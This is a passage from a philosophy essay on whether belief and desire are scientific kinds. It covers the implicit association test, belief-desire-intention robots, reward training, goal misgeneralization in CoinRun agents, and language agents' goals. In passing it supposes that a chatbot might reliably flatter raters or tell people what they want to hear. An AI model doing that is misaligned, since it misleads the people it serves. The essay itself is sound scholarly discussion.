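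Another proposal is that Sydney has two conflicting beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argued in 2018 that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which need not agree. Hensel's *Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach* gives the example of someone who stores the belief that Marty loves cheesecake in one part of the brain and the belief that he hates it in another. The context determines which belief affects what the person says or does. Jenson objects that people attribute contradictory beliefs only as a last resort, because they assume that others are rational, and that such attributions make behaviour harder to predict. If Sydney believes both that the walkway is safe and that it isn't, the practical syllogism predicts both that she will stroll and that she will turn back. The fragment view can avoid this only by adding an account of when each belief is active, and that account would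 then provide most of the explanation.

Eric Schwitzgebel says that people in such conflicts are *in between* believing and not believing. Jenson objects to this, using the example of Sarah, a professor who has argued in print that biological races aren't real and has worked for civil rights, but who rejects a disproportionate number of university applicants with names such as DeShawn and LaTonya. Saying that she sort of believes in racial equality doesn't explain her decisions or help her change them.

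### When measures of belief disagree

Jenson concludes that cognitive science should give up the category of belief, though he does not object to everyday talk of beliefs. He starts from the philosopher William Wimsatt's notion of *robustness*. Something is robust if independent ways of detecting it agree. In the early twentieth century, when some scientists still doubted that molecules existed, the physicist Jean Perrin compared 13 ways of working out how many molecules are in a standard amount of a substance. The methods used phenomena as different as radioactive decay and the jiggling of particles in a liquid. They all gave practically the same number, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if molecules did not exist.

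Jenson calls an entity *fragile* if independent and supposedly reliable measures of it differ radically and nobody can explain the difference away. One of his examples is phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Wood ash weighs less than the wood did, as the theory predicted, but metals gain weight when they burn. General personality traits are another example, and they seem to depend heavily on context. The anthropologist Richard Shweder reported that the child who is most assertive at breakfast isn't the most assertive in the playroom.

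Jenson recognises two broad ways to detect beliefs, listening to what people say and watching what else they do, and cites experiments in which the two seem to conflict. In Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 study, shoppers choosing between four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the right, but explained their choice by its colour or texture. In studies by Paul Rozin and colleagues, people didn't want to wear a sweater that had supposedly belonged to Hitler, even after a thorough wash, or to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, although they acknowledged that the fudge was harmless.

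These experiments don't show much disagreement about belief. The shoppers said one pair was better and chose that pair, so their words and actions agreed. Their mistake was about what had caused the choice. The person who refuses the fudge may not want to eat something that looks disgusting. As with Sydney and the jug in her fridge, we have to look at other actions to decide. Someone who believed the experimenter was serving dog faeces would presumably warn the next participant or complain to the university.

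### Implicit association tests

Jenson's main evidence comes from the implicit association test, or IAT, which Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the race version, participants use two keys to sort words and faces as quickly as they can. In one set of trials, they press one key for a European American face or a good word, such as "joy", and the other for an African American face or a bad word, such as "horrible". Then the pairings change, so that African American faces share a key with good words. Most participants are slower in this arrangement, and researchers treat the difference in speed as a measure of implicit bias. When asked directly and anonymously, many of the same people say they like both groups equally.

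Lane and colleagues reviewed results collected online and reported an average preference for white people of 0.80 on the implicit measure and 0.31 in participants' own reports, measured in Cohen's *d* (the average difference divided by the typical spread of scores). The two averages differ in strength but not direction, although Jenson describes the conflict between the measures as the widest possible. It is also not obvious that the test measures a belief. Jenson infers beliefs from preferences, on the grounds that someone with racist attitudes probably has them because of racist beliefs. But a participant might respond slowly to a pairing because they have often come across the opposite association, whether or not they accept it. A slow key press is also not an attempt to do anything, so the practical syllogism doesn't explain it, just as it doesn't explain trembling.

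If the IAT reveals what people really believe, it should predict what they do. In 2009 Greenwald and colleagues combined results from 184 samples, with about 14,900 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.27 between IAT scores and measures of behaviour, judgement or bodily response, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation between people. Self-reports did better overall, at 0.36, but for behaviour between black and white people they averaged 0.12, compared with 0.24 for the IAT. In 2013 Oswald and colleagues reanalysed the studies of race with different criteria and put the IAT's correlation at about 0.15. In 2019 Kurdi and colleagues analysed 217 research reports, with 36,071 participants, and found an average of about 0.10. Studies that followed good practices, such as closely matching the test to the behaviour, averaged 0.37, while those that did worst on these criteria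 averaged 0.02.

The low correlations count against the idea that the IAT uncovers a hidden belief that controls behaviour. They also weaken Jenson's argument, which needs reliable measures. When the same person takes an IAT twice, the two scores correlate at only about 0.5, so IAT scores can't be expected to correlate closely with other measures. Noise in one instrument is also a poor reason to reject the thing it is meant to measure, as it would have been for Perrin in the case of molecules.

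A more direct test is to change people's scores and see whether their behaviour changes too. In 2019, Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies, with more than 87,000 participants, in which researchers tried to change scores on implicit measures. They found that the changes were usually small, and they saw no sign that these led to changes in behaviour. Most of the studies used a single short session, so a lasting change might have more effect. For now, it would be rash to treat an IAT score as a measure of one of the two states that explain actions.

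### Whether people believe whatever they understand

The case for belief as a scientific kind would be stronger if psychologists had found something true of beliefs that doesn't follow from the definition of belief. According to Hensel, Porot and Mandelbaum's *The Science of Belief* (2021) defends one candidate, the claim that people automatically accept what they hear or read and need effort only to reject it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert traced this idea to Spinoza and contrasted it with Descartes's view that we first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it.

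In a 1990 experiment by Gilbert, Krull and Malone, participants read statements about the meanings of supposed Hopi words, such as "A monishna is a star". After each statement, they learned whether it was true or false. On some trials a tone sounded straight afterwards, and they had to press a button. Later they judged which statements had been true. If people accept statements automatically but need effort to reject them, the interruption should impair memory for false statements more than for true ones, and it did. Participants correctly identified 55% of the false statements without an interruption, but only 35% with one. For the true statements, the figures were 55% and 58%.

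Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone then studied decisions in 1993. Participants read crime reports in which true statements appeared in black and false ones in red, and then recommended prison sentences. Some also had to watch for a particular digit as they read. These participants recommended about 11 years if the false statements made the crime sound worse, and about 6 years if they made it sound less serious. Participants without the distraction recommended about 7 and 6 years, respectively.

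Later experiments raised doubts about what these results mean. Participants who learned that a monishna is *not* a star learned almost nothing, so they had little to remember. In 2005, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements that are informative when false, such as that somebody owns a television, and interruptions no longer made people more likely to treat them as true. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann found in 2009 that distraction was less likely to stop people from rejecting a false claim if they had firm knowledge of the subject. When Street and Kingstone let participants say that they were unsure, in 2017, the bias towards "true" disappeared. They concluded that people under pressure had been undecided and had guessed. However, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein found in 2018 that false statements in crime reports influenced people even when nothing distracted them.

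These experiments show that people often fail to discount information they know to be false. They don't show that everyone briefly believes every claim when they first understand it, because a participant who had forgotten the label "false" would give the same answers. A narrower generalisation, about unfamiliar claims that people have no reason to doubt, could still be true. It would be the sort of discovery that makes a category useful to a science, since the idea of belief doesn't imply that rejecting a claim should be harder than accepting it.

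The belief that the walkway is unsafe would need a different origin, because nobody has told Sydney that the glass will break. It only looks as though nothing is holding her up, and people don't automatically believe what they see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them and believes they are equal.

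### One reasoning system, or several ways of believing

Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2023), in *The Puzzle of Belief*, use the same illusion to argue that cognitive science can't simply replace beliefs with perceptions and memories. People also sometimes seem to remember events that they don't believe happened, so believing must be more than having a perception or a memory. On their account, believing an idea means processing a representation in a certain way, wherever it came from, so there may be no separate store of beliefs.

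Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo doubt that there is only one way of believing. Nobody can decide to believe that today is Tuesday, but ethnographers describe people who seem to choose their religious beliefs. Some beliefs track how things are, while others signal that a person belongs to a group or help them find peace. Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo propose studying which properties of beliefs go together. If voluntary beliefs also tend to be less sensitive to evidence and to vary more with context, they may form a kind of their own. On this account, which is close to Boyd's, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, and experiments would determine how many clusters there are.

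Their division doesn't correspond to the conflict on the walkway, because a creed and a belief about train times can both be conscious and carefully considered yet differ in kind. So even if their division is correct, we would still have to decide whether Sydney's fear involves any kind of believing.

Mugg (2024), in *Cognitive Architectures, Kinds, and Belief*, also treats kinds as clusters of causal properties, but looks for belief in the structure of human reasoning. Jenson suggests replacing belief with two types of representation, one automatic and one under deliberate control, which roughly match the fast and slow systems of many psychological theories. Mugg argues that there is a single reasoning system, which can work automatically or under control, and consciously or unconsciously. If so, the difference between automatic and controlled responses is no reason to divide belief in two.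 Mugg argues that belief in this architecture is a "settling state" and has "inferential promiscuity", meaning that it can serve as a premise in reasoning about all sorts of subjects.

By that standard, Sydney's fear doesn't involve a belief that the walkway is unsafe. She doesn't infer that the people ahead of her are about to die, that the company will face lawsuits, or that she should call a ranger. She can, however, use her belief that the walkway is safe to plan the afternoon. This standard seems a better way to draw Gendler's distinction than asking whether a state responds to evidence, because even a stubborn belief can be a premise in many inferences. It is harder to apply to Sarah, whose bias may affect her view of an applicant's essay, grades and prospects.

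### Belief without an inner item

Dispositionalists hold that believing something is a matter of how a person tends to act, reason and feel. Unlike everyone discussed so far, they need not identify the belief with a particular state inside Sydney's head. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends a version on which the facts about belief depend entirely on actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, so the deeper architecture of the mind matters only through its effects on these.

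On this view, there is nothing further to discover about what Sydney really believes once we know how she would speak, reason, feel and act in various situations. She fits most, but not all, of the pattern for believing that the walkway is safe. This partly answers Jenson's complaint about in-between belief. "She sort of believes it" is uninformative, but it summarizes a pattern that we can describe in as much detail as we like, for example by saying that she will recommend the walkway to a friend but hesitate at the first pane. The pattern still doesn't explain why her reactions conflict, and a dispositionalist has to leave that to psychology.

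This view relies on a weak account of kinds, which requires only that the dispositions go together reliably enough for us to infer the rest from some of them, much as Slater asks only for a stable cluster. People with very different brains could share a belief, and perhaps machines could too. Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski report in *Unreal Beliefs*, their introduction to a journal issue on a book of the same name, that Schwitzgebel would credit current AI systems only with "belief\*", which has the behavioural and inferential side of belief without the conscious experience.

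### Posłajko's claim that beliefs exist but aren't real

Krzysztof Posłajko's 2024 book argues that beliefs exist but are not real. He uses "real" for what David Lewis called natural properties. Horowitz explains in *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation* that such properties must figure in causal explanations, mark objective similarities between things, and connect to more fundamental properties. Posłajko thinks belief fails all three tests. It can still be true that Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge, just as it can be true that something is a chair although chairs are not a natural kind.

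In the book, Posłajko compares two people who both believe that John F. Kennedy went to Harvard. One is an academic who studies American presidents, and the other is a student who has no interest in politics but happens to remember the fact. They would say and do different things as a result, and the processes in their brains probably differ too. Posłajko infers that no deep similarity makes the same description true of both.

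Horowitz replies that if we describe their beliefs in full detail, the academic's belief may differ in content from the student's, in which case the example doesn't involve two people with the same belief. If the contents are the same, the two beliefs would have the same effects when combined with the same other beliefs and desires, and states with the same effects are probably alike in their functional organisation. This is a good reply, but describing the beliefs in such detail brings back the holism problem.

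Posłajko accepts that some functional kinds are natural. *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, his response to critics, contrasts valves with predators. We can say almost nothing about all valves except what follows from the definition, whereas predators apparently share many properties besides hunting other animals. He thinks beliefs are like valves and heads of state. Heads of state exist, and diplomats have good reason to treat them as a group, but some have nearly absolute power while others mainly open hospitals, and no interesting generalisation covers them all. He relies on a liberal account of kinds, associated with Muhammad Ali Khalidi, which requires surprising generalisations but no hidden essence. He calls his conclusion tentative because someone could still discover such generalisations about belief.

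Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, thinks people rely on them every day. Detectives, for example, catch suspects by keeping track of who believes what. Economists' predictions about money also depend on people's attitudes, but that doesn't stop money from being a kind. Zawidzki adopts Boyd's account of kinds and argues that the mechanism behind belief needn't be a computational one inside the head. He suggests two others:

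- Natural selection might produce creatures that we can reliably interpret as having beliefs and desires, because it favours good design. This idea comes from Daniel Dennett. On it, the rules of rational thought need be no more explicit in the brain than the principles of aerodynamics are in a bird's wing.
- Communities might maintain beliefs as social roles, an idea that draws on Robert Brandom. Someone who says that Cleveland is north of Columbus takes on a commitment to Columbus's being south of Cleveland, and other people hold them to it. Their expectations train speakers to behave in predictable ways.

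Zawidzki acknowledges that both ideas give up part of the everyday conception of belief, but he argues that any systematic account must do so because the everyday conception is inconsistent. Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, likewise argues that if social practices are enough to make beliefs exist, they also make them real by Posłajko's own definition.

Posłajko answers that the social role of a believer is too thin to support predictions. In an example he borrows from Crispin Wright, two people believe the sea is cold, but one stays on the beach because he dislikes cold water and the other plunges in because he enjoys it. The belief predicts little by itself, but the practical syllogism never implied otherwise. The example therefore counts against treating this particular belief as a kind, but is much weaker evidence against treating belief in general as one. Posłajko's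 better reply would be that the practical syllogism is part of what "belief" means, so it is no more a discovery than the fact that valves control flow. Jenson says something similar about the generalisations that Loar used to define belief. If they are right, the status of belief depends more on the claim that people automatically accept new information than on the practical syllogism, and the evidence for that claim is weaker.

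Posłajko also denies that beliefs cause actions. He argues that what someone's thought is about depends partly on how they acquired their concepts, and new evidence can't alter the past. When evidence changes what a person does, it works by changing their present internal state. Horowitz agrees about the mechanism but points out that we could equally call the present state a belief, and say that its history makes it a belief about one thing rather than another. Similarly, a banknote is genuine because of where it was printed, but a shopkeeper accepts the note itself. Horowitz regards the choice between these descriptions as purely terminological.

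Bantegnie, in *Dispositionalism and Realism*, objects that Posłajko's definition of reality is unfair to dispositionalists. Posłajko concedes that dispositions joined by lawlike generalisations would be partly real, and that dispositions with a common underlying basis could be fully real. He has more trouble with Piotr Kozak's argument that rules of reasoning can change how people think only if people's beliefs about those rules have effects. Posłajko accepts the consequence that nobody changes their reasoning by deliberately adopting a rule. He suggests that people improve through unconscious processes that respond to criticism, and admits that this may be a serious drawback of his view.

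### Bringing back the laws

Hensel thinks the debate went wrong when philosophers began asking about the concept of belief apart from the laws in which it appears. If "belief" names a natural kind, defenders of belief can say that earlier theories were mistaken about that kind's properties, as people once were about gold. They can then give up inner sentences, consistency and the single belief box one after another and still claim that belief is real, but Hensel asks why anyone should care about what is left.

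He sees another problem in the accounts of kinds themselves. The strict accounts, which require sharp boundaries and a single hierarchy, exclude respectable scientific kinds such as acids and biological species. The liberal ones rely on predictive success, which people who think categories are mere conventions also accept. Doctors used the category of choleric personality for well over a thousand years, and by the standards of the time it supported many useful predictions, perhaps more than argon does, since argon hardly reacts with anything.

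Hensel's remedy is to ask which generalisations are true of the states that someone calls beliefs, and how far they agree with those of everyday psychology. This is close to Fodor's third condition for vindicating belief and desire. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's fragments often contradict one another, whereas everyday explanations assume that a person's beliefs are mostly consistent. By Hensel's test, then, their theory, if correct, might replace the everyday notion of belief and keep only the word. Posłajko replies that philosophers can avoid the problem by keeping the two features they care about, propositional content and causing action. But Sydney's fear on the walkway might have both, since it causes her to grip the rail and we could describe it as representing that she is about to fall.

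The practical syllogism separates the two states better. The state that makes Sydney say the walkway is safe will combine with almost any desire she has. If she wants a photograph, she walks out to take one, and if she wants to reassure a nervous child, she takes the child along. Her fear produces much the same behaviour whatever else she wants. Only one of the two states therefore fits the law as a belief, and Gendler's description seems the best. Sarah's bias is harder to rule out as a belief. It may influence whom she admits, whom she hires and whose work she trusts, and the more of her aims it combines with, the stronger the case for calling it a belief.

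## Chess programs, agents with goal lists and what counts as a goal state

Engineers can read the code of many machines, but nobody can look inside Sydney's head to see how her belief about the walkway differs from her fear. Very different code can produce similar behaviour.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett reported that the designer of one chess program had said of another, "it thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark would be useful to an opponent, but no line of the program's code corresponded to it.

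Suppose a chess program looks a few moves ahead and scores each position it could reach, partly by counting the squares its pieces can move to. The queen can't move at all at the start of a game, but it can reach 27 squares from the middle of an empty board. Bringing the queen out raises the score, so the program tends to do it, even though its code has no rule about queens or openings.

It is hard to say whether this program wants to bring its queen out early, or wants to win and believes that an early queen helps. A single number, the weight on mobility, serves as both the desire and the belief. If a programmer increases it, the program will act as if it were surer that mobility wins games, or as if it liked mobility more. The desire to win, combined with a belief about queens, is the better guess, because the program gives checkmate the highest score and will leave the queen at home if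 it finds a mate that way. But if we wanted it to give a beginner an interesting game, somebody would have to rewrite the scoring, because the program has no separate belief about queens to apply to the new goal.

Fodor's reply to the example, in *Psychosemantics*, requires an inner representation only for thoughts that occur as steps in a mental process, and thinking about getting the queen out is never a step in the program's calculations. This protects his theory, but it also implies that the designer's remark doesn't describe a belief of the kind the theory is about.

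### A robot with lists

Engineers developed belief-desire-intention agents partly from Michael Bratman's work on planning in the 1980s. The code of such an agent contains a list of beliefs, a list of goals, and a list of intentions, which are the plans the agent has adopted.

Picture a robot in a hallway between two rooms. Its belief list contains *in(coffee, left room)* and its goal list contains *have(coffee)*. It also has a library of recipes, including this one: to achieve *have(X)*, if *in(X, R)* is on the belief list, go to R and pick up X. One cycle of its loop runs as follows:

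1. The robot updates its belief list from its camera.
2. It looks for a goal that it has not yet achieved and finds *have(coffee)*.
3. It searches the library for a recipe with a result of that form. The recipe above fits if X is coffee.
4. It checks the recipe's condition against the belief list, finds *in(coffee, left room)*, and sets R to the left room.
5. It puts the completed plan on the intention list, starts driving left, and returns to step 1.

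If someone carries the coffee across the hall in view of the camera, step 1 changes the belief, and a well-designed robot drops the plan and turns round. The match depends on the word "coffee" recurring. If the belief list had *in(espresso, left room)* instead, step 4 would fail and the robot would stay in the hall, much as Fred wrote no letter to Clemens after hearing about Twain. Even in this design, the labels don't quite follow folk psychology, because the recipe library, not the belief list, contains the robot's belief that going to where the coffee is will get it coffee.

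In 1982 the computer scientist Allen Newell stated an engineer's version of the practical syllogism. His principle of rationality is that if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Newell applied the principle at what he called the knowledge level, where an engineer describes a machine by its goals and knowledge and ignores how it stores them. It therefore covers the chess program as well as the robot. Newell also saw that the principle often does not determine what an agent will do. If two actions would each achieve the goal, it permits either, so he added principles for such cases and for conflicts between goals.

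### Beliefs without lists

According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that the view assigns beliefs and desires together. A system desires the goals that its actions promote, and it believes whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. So the lack of a line of code stating the chess program's belief about its queen doesn't show that the program lacks that belief. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, likewise note that an interpretationist doesn't require any particular internal state to correspond to each belief or intention.

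One worry is that this view attributes beliefs too readily. In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that the view credits artificial systems with too many mental states. Dennett's usual answer, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) report it in *AI Wellbeing*, is that attributing beliefs to a system has to explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. We can predict a thermostat perfectly well from its wiring, so on this test it has no beliefs. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's next move by working through its instructions by hand, but a good player can often predict it by asking which move would help the program win.

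In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that the beliefs we attribute in this way are more than useful fictions. Suppose a string of 1,000 zeros and ones alternates except for ten errors. Listing every digit takes 1,000 bits, but giving the rule and the positions of the errors, at about 10 bits each, takes only a little over 100. For Dennett, the pattern is real because this shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Saying that the program wants to win is likewise a shorter description, with some errors. He accepted the awkward consequence that two interpreters might find different patterns with different errors, and that there might be no further fact about which of them was right.

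Those who demand a distinct inner state often appeal to an example that Ned Block published in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next one. Its behaviour would be easy to interpret, but few people would say it believed anything. The machine could not exist, since its table would be larger than the universe, and a defender of Dennett can fairly ask how much it shows about actual machines. The example does show that what people mean by "belief" includes something about how behaviour is produced.

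Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a method that other researchers use to look for distinct inner states in language models. These researchers list the standard features of belief, of desire and of intention, and then look for an internal state that has exactly one of the three sets. The robot's *in(coffee, left room)* would count as a belief. The chess program's mobility weight has some features of a belief and some of a desire, so the method could not classify it. Friedman and Duede consider such methods too fragile and want to ground interpretation in behaviour.

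### What going left shows

The robot's behaviour alone doesn't show what its goals are. If we see it go left but can't read its lists, we can't tell whether it wants to be in the left room, wants coffee and believes the coffee is there, or wants tea and has mistaken the coffee for tea. Each pair of belief and goal satisfies the practical syllogism. Rosenberg raised the same problem about people.

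Decision theory lets us state exactly what the observation shows. Let coffee be worth 10 to the robot, let *p* be the probability it assigns to the coffee being on the left, and let *v* be any extra value it places on being in the left room. Going left has an expected utility of 10*p* + *v*, and going right has 10(1 − *p*). The robot goes left if *v* is greater than 10(1 − 2*p*). A robot that is 90% sure the coffee is on the left and doesn't care which room it is in meets this condition. So does one that thinks the chance is only 20% but values being in the left room at 7, because 7 is greater than 6.

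More observations help. If we let the robot see us move the coffee to the right and it now goes right, a simple liking for the left room no longer explains what it does. But some pairs survive every such test. Compare these two robots:

| | Chance coffee is on the left | Value of coffee found on the left | Chance coffee is on the right | Value of coffee found on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot A** | 50% | 10 | 50% | 10 |
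| **Robot B** | 80% | 6.25 | 20% | 25 |

For both robots, each side contributes 5 to expected utility. If new evidence changes their probabilities by the same rule, the two robots' products stay proportional, so the robots will keep making the same choices. To tell them apart, we have to assume that coffee is worth the same wherever the robot finds it. That assumption is sensible, and people make it about one another all the time, but it concerns what the robot wants, and the robot's choices can't establish it.

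If a robot stores its beliefs and goals in lists, reading its code would settle the matter. Suppose the belief list gives the left room a probability of 80%, and the robot also uses that figure for other purposes, such as deciding where to send a colleague who wants coffee. Then we have reason to prefer the second description. An interpretationist could accept this, since sending the colleague is also behaviour. The two sides disagree only when no actual or possible behaviour would distinguish the pairs. In such cases, Dennett thinks there is nothing left to find out, while Fodor thinks the inner sentences might still differ.

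### Whether goals are one kind

So far a goal has been whatever fills the desire clause of the practical syllogism. Several theories define this state more fully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Dennis Stampe's objection to the most common, the dispositional theory. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and the belief itself makes her serve that way. She is disposed to do what she thinks will lead to a double fault, which the theory counts as wanting one, but she doesn't want one.

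Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid the problem by treating a desire as a state whose function is to produce action, as a heart's function is to pump blood. Beliefs about double faults don't have the function of causing double faults, even when they do cause them. Fred Dretske tied desire to learning instead. On his view, a creature's desires determine which outcomes will reinforce its behaviour. If water reinforces whatever a thirsty rat did just before getting it, the rat wants water. Timothy Schroeder later turned this idea into a full definition, on which to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning.

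In Sydney's case these theories mostly agree. She is disposed to get water, her thirst presumably has the function of making her get it, and getting it makes her more likely to use the same tap again. If the three features reliably go together because one mechanism produces them, desire is a good candidate for a natural kind in Boyd's sense. A machine, however, can have some of these features without the others.

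Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with agents that learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. The theories disagree about what such an agent wants:

- By its dispositions, it wants to reach the right-hand end.
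- By function, it arguably wants the coin, because running right became established only because it led to the coin.
- On Schroeder's theory, the coin drove the learning, but code outside the network detected the coin and gave the reward. If that code counts as part of the agent, the agent wanted the coin during training. If it doesn't, or once training has stopped, it is unclear that the agent wants anything.

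(One could also say that the agent wants the coin and believes it is at the end. But the coin is in plain view, and a belief that never responds to such evidence isn't much of a belief.)

### Why a reward need not be a goal

It is tempting to assume that a system trained by reward wants reward. A common form of the training procedure shows why this doesn't follow. After the network takes an action *a* in a situation *s* and receives a reward *r*, the procedure changes the network's parameters, θ, roughly like this:

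θ ← θ + α(*r* − *b*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gives to action *a* in situation *s*, ∇ marks the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the logarithm of that probability, *b* is a typical reward, and α sets the size of the step. If the reward was better than usual, the action becomes more likely in similar situations, and if it was worse, less likely. The reward affects how the network changes, but the network need not receive it as an input or represent it. A trained agent might come to represent reward and pursue it, if doing so worked well in training, but training with reward does not guarantee this.

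The forum post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* compares a language model's goal of modelling text to the human goal of reproduction. The comparison suggests that modelling text is not the model's own goal. Natural selection led our ancestors to reproduce by giving them desires for food, sex and company, but many of their descendants use contraception. A creature's desires are different from what it was selected for, even if the selection helps to explain them.

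One account of chatbots gives reward a similar role. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, call it the persona selection view and take it mainly from Marks and colleagues. On this view, a language model first learns to simulate many characters, because predicting what people will write requires some grasp of what they believe and want. Later training reinforces the model's hypotheses about which character is speaking when those hypotheses lead to text that earns high reward. This produces a helpful and honest assistant character. If the account is right, reward selects a character who wants to help, and that character needn't care about reward.

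### Goals written in English

Language agents combine parts of both old designs. In 2023 Park and colleagues placed a group of them in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent is a language model plus a program that keeps a file of English sentences called its memory stream. The agent records what it observes, uses the model to rate how important and relevant each memory is, draws general conclusions from the memories, and forms a plan for the day, which it can revise. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

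Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents meet Fodor's three conditions for beliefs and desires. The sentences in the file are true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. They have effects, since the model reads them when it plans. An observer can also use them to predict the agent's behaviour in the everyday way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that the language of thought hypothesis is true of these agents, and that their language of thought is English.

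The first two conditions are hard to dispute. The third depends on what the sentences do, which a label can't guarantee. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested renaming them "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still impressed. The coffee robot passes this test. If we rename its goal list "G0034" throughout the code, the robot still goes to get coffee, because the loop treats that list as a list of goals.

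A language agent is different because the labels are part of the model's input. If we change "Your goal is to plan a party" to "G0034: plan a party", the model might treat it as a goal, a reminder or a stray note. The word "goal" affects how the model behaves, but only because training has shaped how the model responds to English.

This makes Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account of the two attitudes less tidy than the belief box. They suggest that an agent believes that P if its memory stream contains a sentence with the content that P, and desires that P if the stream contains "You desire that P". But the content of that second sentence is that the agent desires P, so by their first rule the agent believes that it desires P. In people, believing that one wants something is a different state from wanting it. A student can sincerely believe that she wants to be a doctor and then find that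 she doesn't when the application form arrives.

They could reply that the surrounding program feeds such sentences into planning, and this gives them the functional role of desires. That seems right as far as it goes, and it can be checked by experiment:

1. Delete the sentence about the party. The invitations should stop.
2. Replace the party with a book sale. The agent should now ask residents for books, using what it already knows about where they live.
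3. Replace "You want to plan a party" with "Your neighbour wants to plan a party". The agent may mention the party, but it shouldn't start organising one.
4. Add a memory that the café is closed on the day. The agent should look for another venue and keep the aim.

An agent that passed all four tests would have a state that combines with changing beliefs as the practical syllogism requires. The party is good evidence for part of this, since the agent took account of what it learned from the residents.

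Even then, perhaps the agent has only one standing aim, to carry out whatever role the file describes, and its other states are beliefs about that role. Similarly, a waiter who reads "table six wants soup" brings soup because he wants to do his job, and he learns from the note how to do it. Suppose the file contained the goal of poisoning the guests, and the model refused to plan it. The sentence stating that goal would look less like a desire and more like an instruction that the model follows if it has no objection. In Smallville, nothing in the file would lead the model to refuse, so we would predict the same behavior whether we described the stated goal as a desire or as an instruction.

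Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raise a related problem. A marionette's behaviour can be easy to interpret, but we don't credit it with a mind, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. They propose this as a general test, and use it to deny beliefs and desires to fictional characters and to Microsoft. But a language agent's next action comes from a model that predicts what someone with the agent's history and goals would do. If the model has beliefs about the agent's behaviour, the agent seems to fail the test in the same way as a character in a novel. To avoid this, they must hold either that the model lacks such beliefs or that the model and the file count as one thinker. The second option seems more natural, since neither the model nor the file would organise a party by itself.

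### What ChatGPT wants

When a system has no file of goals, there is less evidence about whether it has any. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a language model could represent the world but behave in too disorganised a way to have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Lederman are more willing to attribute them. According to Berger and Dung, Goldstein and Lederman hold that the best theory of a system's beliefs and desires is the one that scores highest on a combination of predictive accuracy, precision and tractability. Goldstein and Lederman don't regard the beliefs and desires attributed this way as second-rate, and compare them to tectonic plates, which exist if the best theory of geology includes them.

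Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a rhyming birthday poem for an aunt who keeps bees. The hypothesis that it wants to produce the most probable next word may be accurate, but to use it we would have to know the probabilities, which are most of what we were trying to predict. The hypothesis that it wants to help, and believes the user would like a poem with bees in it, is easy to apply and fairly precise. A third hypothesis, that it wants high ratings, gives much the same prediction unless raters prefer flattery to the truth. By this test, the hypothesis that it wants to help does best in the ordinary case, though it will do worse wherever the system reliably tells people what they want to hear.

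On a rival hypothesis, ChatGPT is only playing a helpful character. Berger and Dung observe that role-play is hard to distinguish from the real thing, partly because it is often unclear what the role-play view predicts. Goldstein and Lederman treat each conversation as involving its own agent, so they avoid looking for one set of desires behind all the characters. One agent can want to fix a user's code while another wants to win an argument as Napoleon. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers similarly holds that what we talk to is tied to a conversation's thread of memory, but he speaks of *quasi*-beliefs and *quasi*-desires, states that explain behaviour as beliefs and desires do. He leaves open whether they are genuine beliefs and desires.

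Experiments on choices show how unsettled such desires can be. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) had language models divide money between themselves and someone else, and most models favoured equal splits. The researchers fitted a standard formula in which a person loses β units of utility for every dollar they have more than the other person. If two people have 50 dollars each and one takes another dollar from the other, the taker gains 1 unit of utility from the money, but the gap grows by 2 dollars, which lowers the taker's utility by 2β. An equal split is therefore best for the person dividing the money if β is more than a half. The models' estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than people's typically is.

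But the researchers could shift the models towards keeping more by rewording the prompt to hide the social setting, or by using control vectors, which change a network's internal activity directly. The rewording might have changed the model's desires, or it might equally have left β unchanged and removed the belief that there was anybody to share with. The control vectors' effect is harder to explain as a result of new information, since the prompt can stay the same, but we can't tell whether they altered a desire, a belief or neither without knowing what they changed inside the network.

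## Looking for belief states inside neural networks

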